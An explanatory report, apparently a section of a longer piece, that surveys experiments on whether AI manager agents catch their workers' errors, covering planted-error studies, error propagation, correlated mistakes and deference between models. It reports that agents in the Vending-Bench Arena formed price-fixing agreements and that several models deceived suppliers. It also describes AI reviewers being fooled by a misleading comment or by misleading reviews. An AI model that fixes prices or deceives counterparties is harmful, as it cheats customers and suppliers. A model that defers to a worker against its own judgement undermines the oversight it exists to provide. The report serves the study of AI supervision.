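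Misconduct did not reliably lead to better results in the Arena either. Fable 5 started all the price agreements in its five games, yet it finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An agent that refuses to join a cartel can do better than the cartel's members, because their higher prices send customers to its machine. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that in April 2026 GPT-5.5 also beat Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, a claim it attributes to Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes GPT-5.5.

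In the September games, GPT-6 Sol won three of the four and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three models had deceived suppliers, so the ranking does not separate honest agents from dishonest ones. Each made less than it had alone, by 27%, 12% and 25% respectively. Competition probably explains much of the fall, but a manager that saw only its own worker's balance might mistake the fall for poor work.

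To judge oversight, an experimenter would have to count breaches separately from profit, much as Shen and colleagues scored their simulated companies on ethics as well as business value. The experimenter would also need to count agreements that failed to make money, since a manager should stop those too.

### Approvals the Arena does not test

No Arena agent submits its decisions to another for approval, so the games contain no false approvals or false refusals. GPT-5.5 refused a rival's invitations, but that does not show that it would refuse a request from its own worker. A rival has an obvious reason to mislead it, while a worker is supposed to share its goals and may be the only source of the facts it needs.

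Andon Labs could adapt the game to study supervision by giving each competitor a manager that has to approve every price change. Some managers would have only a profit target, while others would also be told to block agreements with rivals. For comparison, other games would have no managers, and half of the agents in them would be told directly not to make agreements with rivals. The managers would need to see the emails as well as the prices, because a rise from $1.60 to $2.15 can be an ordinary business decision if no rival has agreed to match it.

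Such a test should also let the managers write to each other, because a manager that stops its worker from fixing prices might still fix prices with the manager of a competing machine.

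## Experiments on whether a supervisor contains errors

In a live business, nobody knows in advance which of the workers' decisions are wrong, so the errors a manager catches are hard to count. Researchers can instead plant mistakes in the agents' work and measure the damage. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this with six systems of agents in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, and performance fell least in the hierarchical ones.

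### Planted mistakes

In some runs, Huang and colleagues had a language model rewrite one agent's instructions so that it kept doing its job but introduced errors that the other agents were unlikely to detect. In other runs, they left the instructions unchanged and altered the agent's messages before they reached the other agents. By default, they replaced a fifth of the lines in each message with wrong ones. Each system had one faulty agent at a time, and the other agents weren't told about it.

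The agents worked on 164 short programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. They ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, two OpenAI models that are now old.

In the linear systems, each agent handed its work to the next. In the flat systems, the agents worked as equals, and in the hierarchical ones, an agent above the others gave the final answer. On average, performance fell by 23.7% in the linear systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 5.5% in the hierarchical ones. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods of planting errors, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

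These hierarchies also had little in common with Project Vend's. In one, two agents debated a question and a judge chose between their answers. Huang and colleagues think hierarchies did well because the agent at the top saw several attempts at the same task, which made one agent's mistake easier to notice. Seymour Cash usually saw one request and one account of it. A shop that copied the debate would need two workers to price each item separately before the manager saw either price, which would roughly double the work.

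In the main tests, the faulty agent was always one that did the work, such as a coder or a debater. Huang and colleagues also gave faulty instructions to agents that assign work, and this did more damage. One system solved 26.8% of the programming problems with a faulty coder and 22.0% with a faulty product manager. A second system solved 29.3% and 25.3%, respectively. Adding a manager therefore adds another source of errors, and a manager's errors may do more damage than a worker's.

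A single comment misled all six systems. In the published example, an agent spotted a bug in a short program that had no comments. When the same faulty line had a comment saying the bug had been fixed, the agent missed the bug and praised the code. An AI shopkeeper that says it has already checked the supplier's price could mislead its manager in the same way.

### An extra inspector

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the two weaker structures. They added an inspector, an agent that read every message and corrected any errors it found. Separately, they told the existing agents to challenge each other's work. The table shows the percentage of programming problems solved by a linear system with an analyst, a coder and a tester.

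| | No planted errors | Faulty instructions | Altered messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Agents told to challenge each other | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector added | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

The inspector repaired most of the damage from planted errors. Without planted errors, it raised the score by only 0.2 points, or less than one problem. The original system failed about 39 of the 164 problems, so the inspector had plenty left to fix.

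A model reviewing its own work can probably catch planted errors more easily than honest mistakes, because a model that plants an error on request could usually have written the correct line. A model that fails a problem while trying its best may not recognise the failure when it reviews the answer, which is how correlated errors arise. Tests with planted errors may therefore exaggerate how much a manager helps with honest mistakes. An AI shopkeeper that a customer has talked into a bad discount is an intermediate case, because the same model might see that the price was too low if it hadn't read the customer's pleas.

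Telling the agents to challenge each other worked about as well as using the inspector and required no extra agent. It averaged 71.4% across the two kinds of planted error, compared with 71.1% for the inspector. A business considering an AI manager could try this change to its AI workers' instructions first, though in this experiment it lowered the score by 1.6 points when there were no planted errors.

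Obvious mistakes sometimes improved the results. In one conversation, an agent noticed the planted lines and told the coder to fix them, and the coder also fixed an older error that nobody had pointed out. When Huang and colleagues raised the share of wrong lines in a message from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems did better because the other agents noticed that something was wrong and asked for corrections. A manager might similarly stop a sale priced at a tenth of the item's cost but approve one that loses a dollar, and these small losses could add up to more than an occasional large one.

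### What the 17-fold figure measures

A later study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), appears to make a much stronger case for supervision. It reports that errors grew 17.2-fold among agents working independently but only 4.4-fold among agents under a central coordinator. Other papers have repeated both numbers.

Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. In the independent teams, the agents never communicated, and the system joined their answers together without comparing them. In the centralised teams, a coordinator acted as the manager. It divided up the task, reviewed what the other agents sent back and combined it.

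The 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates of how much extra computing work came from coordination failures, based on records of the agents' runs, with the single agent set at 1.0. The 17.2 cannot be a ratio of wrong answers, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, and even a team that failed all of them would have failed less than twice as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites both figures beside a proof that a team of *n* independent agents can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent. The teams in Kim and colleagues' main comparison had no more than four agents, so 17.2 would exceed that limit if it counted failures.

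Kim and colleagues also define a ratio of failed tasks, which answers the business's question more directly:

error ratio = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate).

They put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give slightly different values.

| | Success rate | Error ratio | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 7.2 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 11.4 |
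| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 27.7 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 26.1 |

The coordinated teams failed much less often than the independent ones, but no less often than one agent working alone. On average, the coordinator offset only the extra failures caused by splitting the work among agents that couldn't communicate. It also took nearly four times as many turns as the single agent. The single agent is the fairer comparison for a business that has one AI worker and is considering adding a manager.

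Coordination did reduce some kinds of error. Agents forgot or left out earlier facts in 8.3% of cases under a coordinator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline, and they contradicted themselves less often. Teams that checked each other's work, with or without a coordinator, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average. These teams still completed no more tasks, which suggests that the overhead of coordinating offset the benefit of fewer errors.

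### Where a coordinator helped

The averages hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Single agent | Under a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Planning in a Minecraft game | 56.8% | 28.2% |

On financial analysis, which tested the work of a junior analyst, the coordinated teams did far better than the single agent. The independent agents, whose work nobody reviewed, still beat it by 57%, which implies a success rate of about 55%. The debating teams, which had no manager, reached 60.9%, about two percentage points below the coordinated teams. Most of the gain therefore came from having several agents research a question in parallel.

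The planning game shows how coordination can hurt performance. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, though the first two jobs were unnecessary. Since every team had a fixed computing budget, messages about the work left less computing for the task.

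Kim and colleagues' most reliable finding is that extra agents help less when a single agent is already good at the task. The benefit tended to disappear once the single agent succeeded about 45% of the time. This fits Backlund's view that Claudius needed a strict manager less as it improved. A good shopkeeper may still need supervision, though, because the study counted all failures equally, and one bad contract can cost a shop more than it earns from a hundred good sales.

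The workers' ability also seemed to matter more than the manager's. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on the web research task, teams with strong workers did better than teams with a strong coordinator. A business that can afford only one expensive model might do better to use it for the agent that deals with customers. However, this result comes from a single kind of task, in which the coordinator did not have to refuse contracts or discounts.

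### Missing checks and wrong checks

Besides planting errors to test what a reviewer can do, researchers can use records of ordinary runs to see how often reviewers fail. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks for building teams of agents and sorted the failures into 14 types. Six human experts helped develop the labels, and a language model then applied them to the larger collection.

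The types fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and failures to verify the work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) breaks down the failures using what appears to be Cemri and colleagues' data, although it presents the figures as its own. Failures to verify make up 23.5% of all failures. Agents stopped too early in 6.2% of all failures, checked incompletely or not at all in 8.2%, and checked but reached the wrong verdict in 9.1%.

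Wrong checks were therefore at least as common as missing ones. Requiring a manager to review every order addresses only the missing checks. It may also do harm if people see that an order was reviewed and stop checking it themselves.

The 17.3% for missing and wrong checks is hard to translate into money saved, because it measures how often the researchers blamed the check, not how many failures a better check would have prevented. A check fails only when there is already an error to catch, so those failures usually had an earlier cause. But a good final check could also have caught many failures that the taxonomy puts in the other two groups.

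*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also applied the labels to its own investigation agents. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones contained wrong verification. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the figures were 94% and 50%. Some gap is inevitable, since an agent that submits a wrong answer has usually accepted it first. The 50% is more surprising, because those runs succeeded despite a bad check. An AI manager could likewise have a good sales record and a poor record of checking.

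*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) divides verification failures more finely, for teams in which each agent has its own context. One type is detection without consequence, in which an agent finds the problem but nothing changes, as when MiniCorp's demand agent never paused the out-of-stock products. Another is acting on corroboration that nobody has checked. An agent at HurumoAI would have made this mistake if it had relied on Megan to confirm Kyle's claim about the investment.

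Agents can also skip checks because each assumes that an earlier agent did them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents estimating a probability. The later agents gave a confident answer without verifying that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case from the study, agents criticised each other's answers as equals, and the group persuaded a correct minority to change its view, so open discussion isn't a safe substitute for a check.

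Counts of failure types depend heavily on which language model judges the answers. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several models the same final answers and the same definitions of failure, and they identified different failures. Small differences between categories, such as 8.2% and 9.1%, therefore mean little.

Cemri and colleagues also found some support for giving a manager more authority. In ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company, the success rate rose by 9.4% when the researchers gave the chief executive agent the final say. ChatDev already had a chief executive, so the gain came from settling who decides and doesn't show that the agent was good at spotting errors. Shops can also have trouble with unclear authority, as when Cash and Claudius both tried to handle one purchase.

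The runs in this collection used models that are now outdated, and stronger models probably make fewer of these mistakes. Cemri and colleagues doubted that stronger models would be enough. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they argued that even organisations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if their structure is flawed.

### How one false statement reaches every agent

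A manager that fails to catch an error may also pass it on. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tracked single false statements through teams of agents. They counted an agent as having adopted a statement if its output stated it or depended on it, but not if the agent mentioned it only to reject it. An error's coverage is the share of agents that adopted it.

In their model, an agent can adopt the false statement in each round from any colleague whose messages it reads. Each such colleague that holds the statement has a chance β of passing it on, and an agent that has adopted the statement drops it with chance δ. If *k* colleagues hold it, an agent's chance of adopting it in that round is

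1 − (1 − β)^*k*.

The values that best fitted the experiments with centralised teams were β = 0.67 and δ = 0. If only the manager holds the false statement and repeats it in every message, a worker has a 67% chance of adopting it after one message, 89% after two and 96% after three. Because δ is zero, no worker in the model ever drops it.

Teams of equals had a lower β (0.37), but each agent reads messages from many colleagues. If four of them hold the error, the agent has an 84% chance of adopting it in one round. A small error tends to grow at first if β times a measure of how densely the agents are connected exceeds δ. A business can therefore slow the spread by having agents read fewer of each other's messages or by giving them more ways to discover that a statement is false.

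By the end of the experiments, coverage had reached 100% in centralised teams, 98% in teams of equals, 92% in layered teams and 82% in layered teams whose members could also talk across a layer. Central coordination did worst here, although it had contained errors in Kim and colleagues' study.

The two results are compatible. Kim and colleagues' coordinator was supposed to review its workers' answers before combining them, while Xie and colleagues measured whether a false statement spread once agents were reusing each other's messages. A central manager that talks to every agent is useful if it catches an error, but if it accepts the error, it can efficiently spread it to all of them. If Cash, the chief executive in Project Vend, had told every agent that drinks cost $1 when they cost $2, each of them could have followed those figures and priced drinks at a loss.

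Coverage measures how many agents an error reaches, not how much damage it does. A mistake about the date of an office party could reach every agent and do no harm, while a mistake about a supplier's bank account could do harm by reaching only the agent that pays the supplier. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that teams can filter out errors that agents make separately. The problem arose when agents kept reusing each other's statements over several rounds, as a manager and worker in a long-running shop would.

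Xie and colleagues added software that traced statements back through the messages and intervened when a false one began to spread. The software kept the error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs without changing who reported to whom. For a shop, this suggests recording the source of each figure, so that a manager can see whether a price came from an invoice or from another agent.

### Critics with a veto

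Some designers have copied companies more deliberately. *OrgAgent* (2026), which proposes organising agents "like a Company", draws on management research, including Henry Mintzberg's work on organisational structure. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system with more than 50 agents, in which planners decide on a strategy, executors do the work and critics review it.

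The critics can reject a result even if every other agent approves it. This avoids the problem in Shen and colleagues' consultancy, where agents that objected were left out. The critics also judge the work against criteria the system sets beforehand. If a written rule had required every contract to show how the shop makes money, it would have been harder for Cash to approve the onion deal just because the idea sounded exciting.

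After a rejection, the team tries again without making a new plan. This saves time when the plan was good but the work was careless. Retrying would not have helped with the onion contract, where the plan was bad. Each retry also gives the critic another chance to approve a bad result.

The Team of Rivals also keeps raw data away from the agents that reason about it. These agents write programs to process the data and see only summaries of the results. This leaves more room in their context windows, which might reduce drift. But a critic that reads only a summary can miss what the summary leaves out.

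### Why a discount is harder to check than a program

Most of the evidence for supervision comes from tasks whose answers can be checked, such as programming, where someone can run a faulty program and see it fail. One of the six systems that Huang and colleagues tested used software to check that its code would run, and planted syntax errors barely affected it. Across all six systems, logic errors, which such a check can miss, did more damage than syntax errors.

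Some errors in running a shop resemble the first kind. The invoice shows whether a price is below cost, and the order records show whether a refund is for a real order. The experiments are most relevant to these errors, but these are also the errors that ordinary software can check for without a manager agent.

A goodwill discount is more like the translation and text comparison tasks in Huang and colleagues' study, where agents often overlooked planted errors because there was no strict standard of correctness. Average scores on these tasks fell by only about 5%, compared with 22.6% for programming, but a slightly wrong translation can still score well, while a program with one wrong line may fail completely. The smaller drop therefore offers little reassurance about discounts, because a bad one costs the shop the same amount whether or not anyone recognises it as an error.

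It can be impossible to tell whether a manager's decision was right, even afterwards. Suppose an item costs a shop $10 and sells for $20, and a customer asks for $5 off. If the manager approves, the customer buys and the shop earns $5. If it refuses, the shop earns $10 if the customer buys anyway and nothing if the customer leaves. Refusing is better only if the chance of a sale at full price is above 50%. The shop never learns what would have happened if the manager had made the other choice, so the manager's past decisions can't simply be marked right or wrong.

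An approved decision can also lose money long after the approval. A coding agent learns of its mistake within seconds when a test fails, but Cash would not have known the January price of onions when it drafted its contract in another month. By the time the loss occurs, the original conversation may no longer be in either agent's context window, and neither would connect the loss to the decision that caused it.

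Programming problems also don't involve anyone trying to persuade the manager. In a shop, the customer wants the discount and the worker wants to please the customer, so the manager reads a case that somebody has made as persuasive as possible. The closest test of this is Huang and colleagues' misleading comment, which fooled every system they tried it on.

Kim and colleagues' office tasks come closest to ordinary business work. The coordinated teams did slightly worse than a single agent on them, even though the tasks had clear right answers. This gives little reason to think that the coding results apply to business work.

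A shop could roughly check its AI manager's small decisions by randomly granting one in ten of the discounts the manager refused. It could then compare how much those customers and the customers who were still refused spent over the next three months. After hundreds of refusals, the shop could tell whether refusing made money. This would not work for large contracts, because a small business signs too few to compare and could not afford to approve bad ones at random.

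## Experiments on shared mistakes and deference between models

Anthropic attributed some of Seymour Cash's failures to blind spots that Cash shared with Claudius, since the manager and the worker were the same model. Shared blind spots would explain the onion contract, which both agents liked from the start. They explain Backlund's discount case less well, because Cash apparently saw the problem before giving in.

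Reid and colleagues list shared mistakes and deference as separate failures, which they call "monoculture collapse" and "conformity bias". A manager that shares its worker's mistake would make it even when judging the request alone, while one that defers would have judged correctly alone but changes its answer because of what another agent wrote. The approval looks the same in a log in both cases, but experiments can distinguish them.

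### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. For example, if two models both missed 20 four-option questions and chose the same wrong option on 12 of them, their agreement rate would be 60%. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched on about 7.

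The actual average across pairs drawn from 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, was 60%. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

A manager that checks a worker's answer by comparing it with its own will miss the mistakes they share. In the example, it would catch 8 of the 20 mistakes and pass the other 12. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer it had also given, and underrated models better than itself.

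The agreement rate doesn't help with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a discount, because two agents that are both wrong must have given the same answer. For these decisions, a business needs to know how often both agents err on the same request.

Models from the same developer had an agreement rate about 7 percentage points higher on the Hugging Face leaderboard, but only 2 points higher on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and designs. Using an AI manager from a different developer than the workers therefore removes only some of the shared mistakes, and choosing a very capable manager may reintroduce some of them.

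In one test that resembled office work, twenty models rated how well applicants' CVs fitted job descriptions, and people rated some of the same pairs. The models' errors, measured against the human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65 between typical models from different developers, and sharing a developer made no clear difference. Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings, because if a person misjudged a CV, all the models that judged it correctly would appear to make the same error.

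### Similarity after allowing for accuracy

Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure that allows for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a worker and a manager each make a yes-or-no decision on the same 100 requests, and each gets 90 right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on about 81 requests and both wrong on about 1, so they would agree on about 82. If the manager instead repeats 7 of the worker's 10 mistakes, they are both right on 87 and agree on 94, which gives a similarity of (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. When two agents are equally accurate on yes-or-no decisions, this similarity equals the correlation between their errors.

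Goel and colleagues refined the measure in two ways and called the result CAPA. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice. For example, if one manager gives a 51% probability to approving a request and another gives 49%, they make different decisions even though their judgements are almost the same.

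They then had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. This was partly deserved, since the models most like a good judge also tend to be accurate. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity and marks still had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, though on the multiple-choice version the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

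A manager might therefore be too generous to a worker from the same model family, even if the two run on different models. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that do scientific work, notes that reviewers in these systems usually come from the same model family as the agent they review. It also cites audits in which language models gave inflated scores to papers written by language models and rewarded confident overclaiming.

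Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and the researchers could not establish the cause. They also could not show that similarity itself makes judges generous, because that would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

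More similar mistakes don't necessarily mean that more mistakes get through. If both agents in the example improved from 90% to 98% accuracy while their similarity rose from 0.67 to 0.9, they would both be wrong on about 2 requests in 100 instead of 7. The shop would be much better off, but its manager would catch only about 1 of the worker's mistakes in every 500 requests, down from about 15.

### What a different model adds

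*SynthAVE* (2026) provides the measurement closest to a shop's work. It describes a system for labelling products in online shops. The system used 21 judges, some of which came from the same model family but had different prompts. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families.

In the two-approver example, each agent approves half of the 80 bad requests. If those correlations held there, about 31 bad requests would get through with a manager from the worker's model family and 27 with a manager from another family. Only 20 would get through if the manager were fully independent. Switching families would therefore achieve a little over a third of the reduction possible with full independence.

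Adding more models runs into the same limit. *SynthAVE* estimates that its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel outperformed each judge alone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families provided roughly two votes' worth of information. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

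The best direct evidence for using a second model as a reviewer comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?*, which planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, found 56.7%.

The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. On the 29 documents where every review succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference small enough to be chance. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because it matched words in each review against Korean notes, and most of Claude's reviews in this comparison were in English, while the others were mostly in Korean. The study's single author also could not trace the Claude reviews back to the model's raw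 output.

Which reviewer scored higher also depended on the type of work. Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on code but much lower on tutorials. A lightweight model from a third developer did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, which is a reason for businesses not to try to save money by putting a cheap model from another company in charge.

### Giving up a correct answer

Testing for deference requires a different kind of experiment, in which an agent starts with the right answer and then hears from others. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) had two or three agents debate questions over five rounds. The agents ran on Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B, both now old. In some debates, a judge chose the final answer.

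The paper's main measure, the "disagreement collapse rate", covers debates that began with a disagreement in which at least one agent was right. It is the share of these debates that did not end with every agent agreeing on the right answer. If 10 debates start this way, and 4 end in agreement on the right answer, 3 in agreement on a wrong one and 3 still in dispute, the rate is 60%. Because it includes unresolved debates, it is higher than the rate at which agents were talked out of a correct answer.

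| Two debaters | General knowledge and reasoning, no judge | With a judge | Common sense, no judge | With a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Qwen | 63% | 46% | 82% | 41% |
| Both Llama | 62% | 37% | 86% | 41% |
| One of each | 55% | 42% | 80% | 36% |

A judge leaves no dispute unresolved, so the rate with a judge is how often the judge chose wrongly. The judges did only slightly better than a coin toss between one right and one wrong answer, which would fail 50% of the time. Most questions caused no such disagreement, so without a judge, collapse affected only about one in ten of all the general knowledge questions.

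Mixing the models lowered the collapse rate slightly when there was no judge, but did not make the pair more accurate. On the common-sense questions, the mixed pair answered 81.0% correctly, compared with 83.6% for two Qwen agents and 85.5% for Qwen alone. A different model makes different mistakes, but it may still abandon a correct answer when another agent disagrees.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether appointing a critic helps. They gave each agent one of eight personalities, from a "troublemaker" that stood by its own reasoning to a "peacemaker" that valued harmony. Pairs of peacemakers did worst. The best pair of Qwen agents reached 83.9%, only 0.3 points above the pair with no assigned personality. The best pair of different models, both troublemakers, gained 1.1 points. Even these gains are probably overstated, since each is the best of at least 45 combinations.

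Changing the judge's personality had little effect on accuracy. This suggests a business can't rely on telling an AI manager to be tough, though these judges answered exam questions and never had to resist a worker for hours.

Group discussion may do more harm than good when the other models are wrong. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that peers' answers were more effective at misleading models that had been right than at correcting models that had been wrong. It recommends treating a peer's answer as a claim to check against the original material, not as a vote. In *SLMJury*, no debate outperformed its strongest member.

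### Managers that follow their workers

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in senior roles whose duties are set out in public rules. In one test, an area chair at an academic conference recommended whether to accept a paper, and a program chair made the final decision. Both could read the paper, four reviews and the authors' reply.

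The researchers used another model to write the reviews. In the helpful version, three detailed reviews supported the conference's real decision and a vague one opposed it. In the misleading version, three vague reviews opposed the real decision and a detailed one supported it. The table shows how often the final decision matched the real one. The real decision is a useful reference, but it doesn't prove a paper's quality.

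| What the chairs received | Helpful majority | Misleading majority |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and reviews | 99% | 52% |
| Paper, reviews and a list of their duties | 91% | 72% |

Agents that saw only the paper matched the real decision 69% of the time. Adding misleading reviews lowered the same models' match rate by 17 percentage points, which is a measure of their deference. Removing the numerical scores from the reviews made almost no difference, so the chairs were responding to the arguments in the reviews.

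The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5 followed the misleading majority in 20% of cases, no more often than its own reading of the paper would predict. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, followed it in 71%, 47 percentage points more than its own reading would predict. Language models can therefore avoid deference, and a business can test for it before choosing a manager.

Reminding the chairs of their duties, including deciding independently, removed most of the harm but also made them overrule good majorities more often. Based on the table's averages, the reminder improves results overall only if the majority is misleading in more than about 29% of cases. If a manager's worker is usually right, the reminder could do more harm through extra false refusals than it does good.

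The program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 decisions on misleading reviews. It may have been deferring to the area chair, or the two may have reached the same conclusions separately, since both apparently ran on the same model and had the same documents. Either way, an added tier that almost never changes the decision is poor value for money.

Chairs did far better when a false statement was easy to check. Xie, Zhang and colleagues had the models act as judges in real US Supreme Court cases and planted a false procedural fact in one lawyer's argument. Only 2.9% of rulings repeated the false fact as true. The models could check it against the correct record, though they may also have remembered the cases.

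In a third test, a model acting as chair of a parliamentary committee wrote a report from witnesses' evidence. When it cited a claim to which the witness had attached two limitations, such as a small sample, it left out both 47% of the time, or 33% after a reminder of its duties. These percentages are better for comparing models than as absolute rates, because the people who checked the results differed widely on what counted as leaving a limitation out. The chief executive in the gym membership exchange made a similar omission when it dropped the word "could" from its worker's forecast.

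The subordinates could not argue back because their texts were fixed in advance. The experiment also had no version without ranks, and a model with no title might have followed the reviews just as often.

### What a title changes

Rank seems to matter most when an agent receives advice from above. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* found that labelling an adviser as an authority made models more likely to choose its answer, whether or not the answer was right. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents in which one made a recommendation that conflicted with the guidelines. When the later agents' instructions highlighted that agent's experience, the chain went from never being wrong to always being wrong, even though the same instructions warned that authorities can be mistaken.

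These results suggest that Claudius would have been a poor check on Cash, but they do less to explain why Cash gave in to Claudius. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that a more capable model deferred less when told it was senior, even to partners that might have had useful information. Cash was no more capable than Claudius, which may be why its title didn't make it defer less.

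Giving an agent a title may also change very little. Xie, Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's researchers added a "CEO hierarchy" prompt to groups of agents developing games and reported that it "did not make much difference". *Belief in Authority* (2026) points out that many earlier studies gave agents roles such as supervisor or evaluator and reported better results without examining what bias the roles introduced.

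### Two causes, two remedies

If the manager makes the same mistakes as its worker, a business can try a manager built on a different model. The evidence supports this, but the gain is likely to be modest, and a more capable reviewer may help just as much. Using a different model would probably have done little in Backlund's discount case, where the manager already disagreed with the worker and needed to keep disagreeing.

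If the manager tends to defer, it can decide before reading the worker's recommendation, as in Berger and colleagues' method. The conference experiment gives this only partial support. Chairs without a list of their duties matched the real decision 69% of the time when they saw only the paper, and 52% when they also saw misleading reviews. But adding the list raised the match to 72% even with the misleading reviews. Chairs that saw only the paper also lost the benefit of good reviews, which raised the match from 69% to 99%. A manager that commits to a first decision, then reads the recommendation and gives a reason for any change, might keep most of the protection from bad recommendations and most of the benefit of good ones, but Xie, Zhang and colleagues did not test that sequence.

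Making a manager independent of the worker doesn't help if the manager can't recognise the mistake. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked coding agents whether a finished piece of code was correct without telling them who had written it. The agents had no known author to defer to, but they were still right only 53% of the time. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, moving the review to a fresh session, away from the conversation that had produced the work, didn't significantly improve results either.

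Outside information did help the coding agents. They worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last, and completed 51% of the chains unaided. The figure rose to 59% when an agent whose work failed hidden tests was told only that verification had failed and given one chance to repair it. In a shop, a supplier's invoice could provide such outside information.

Changing how a manager may intervene also has a drawback. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested reviewers who could overturn another agent's decision. Giving them an explicit menu of actions stopped one of two models from making correct decisions wrong, but that model also declined to make useful corrections.

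Anthropic's account of Project Vend describes firmer prompts for Cash, but it doesn't report testing either remedy, whether by running the manager on another developer's model or by having Cash decide before hearing from Claudius. The later move to a newer Claude model can't substitute for such a test, because the two agents' roles changed as well. *SynthAVE* is an e-commerce paper, but its judges checked product labels, and no worker tried to persuade them.

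Anthropic and Andon Labs could take 100 of Cash's approvals that people have since judged to be mistakes and give a fresh copy of the same model only the order, the cost and the shop's rules. If the copy refused 60 of them, the conversation with Claudius would be the likely cause of those 60 errors, and the remedy to try would be having Cash decide before talking with Claudius. They could then give the remaining 40 to a model from another developer. Each model should see every request several times, because its answers can vary between runs. Both should also judge some requests that Cash was right to approve, since a model that refused everything would otherwise pass the test.
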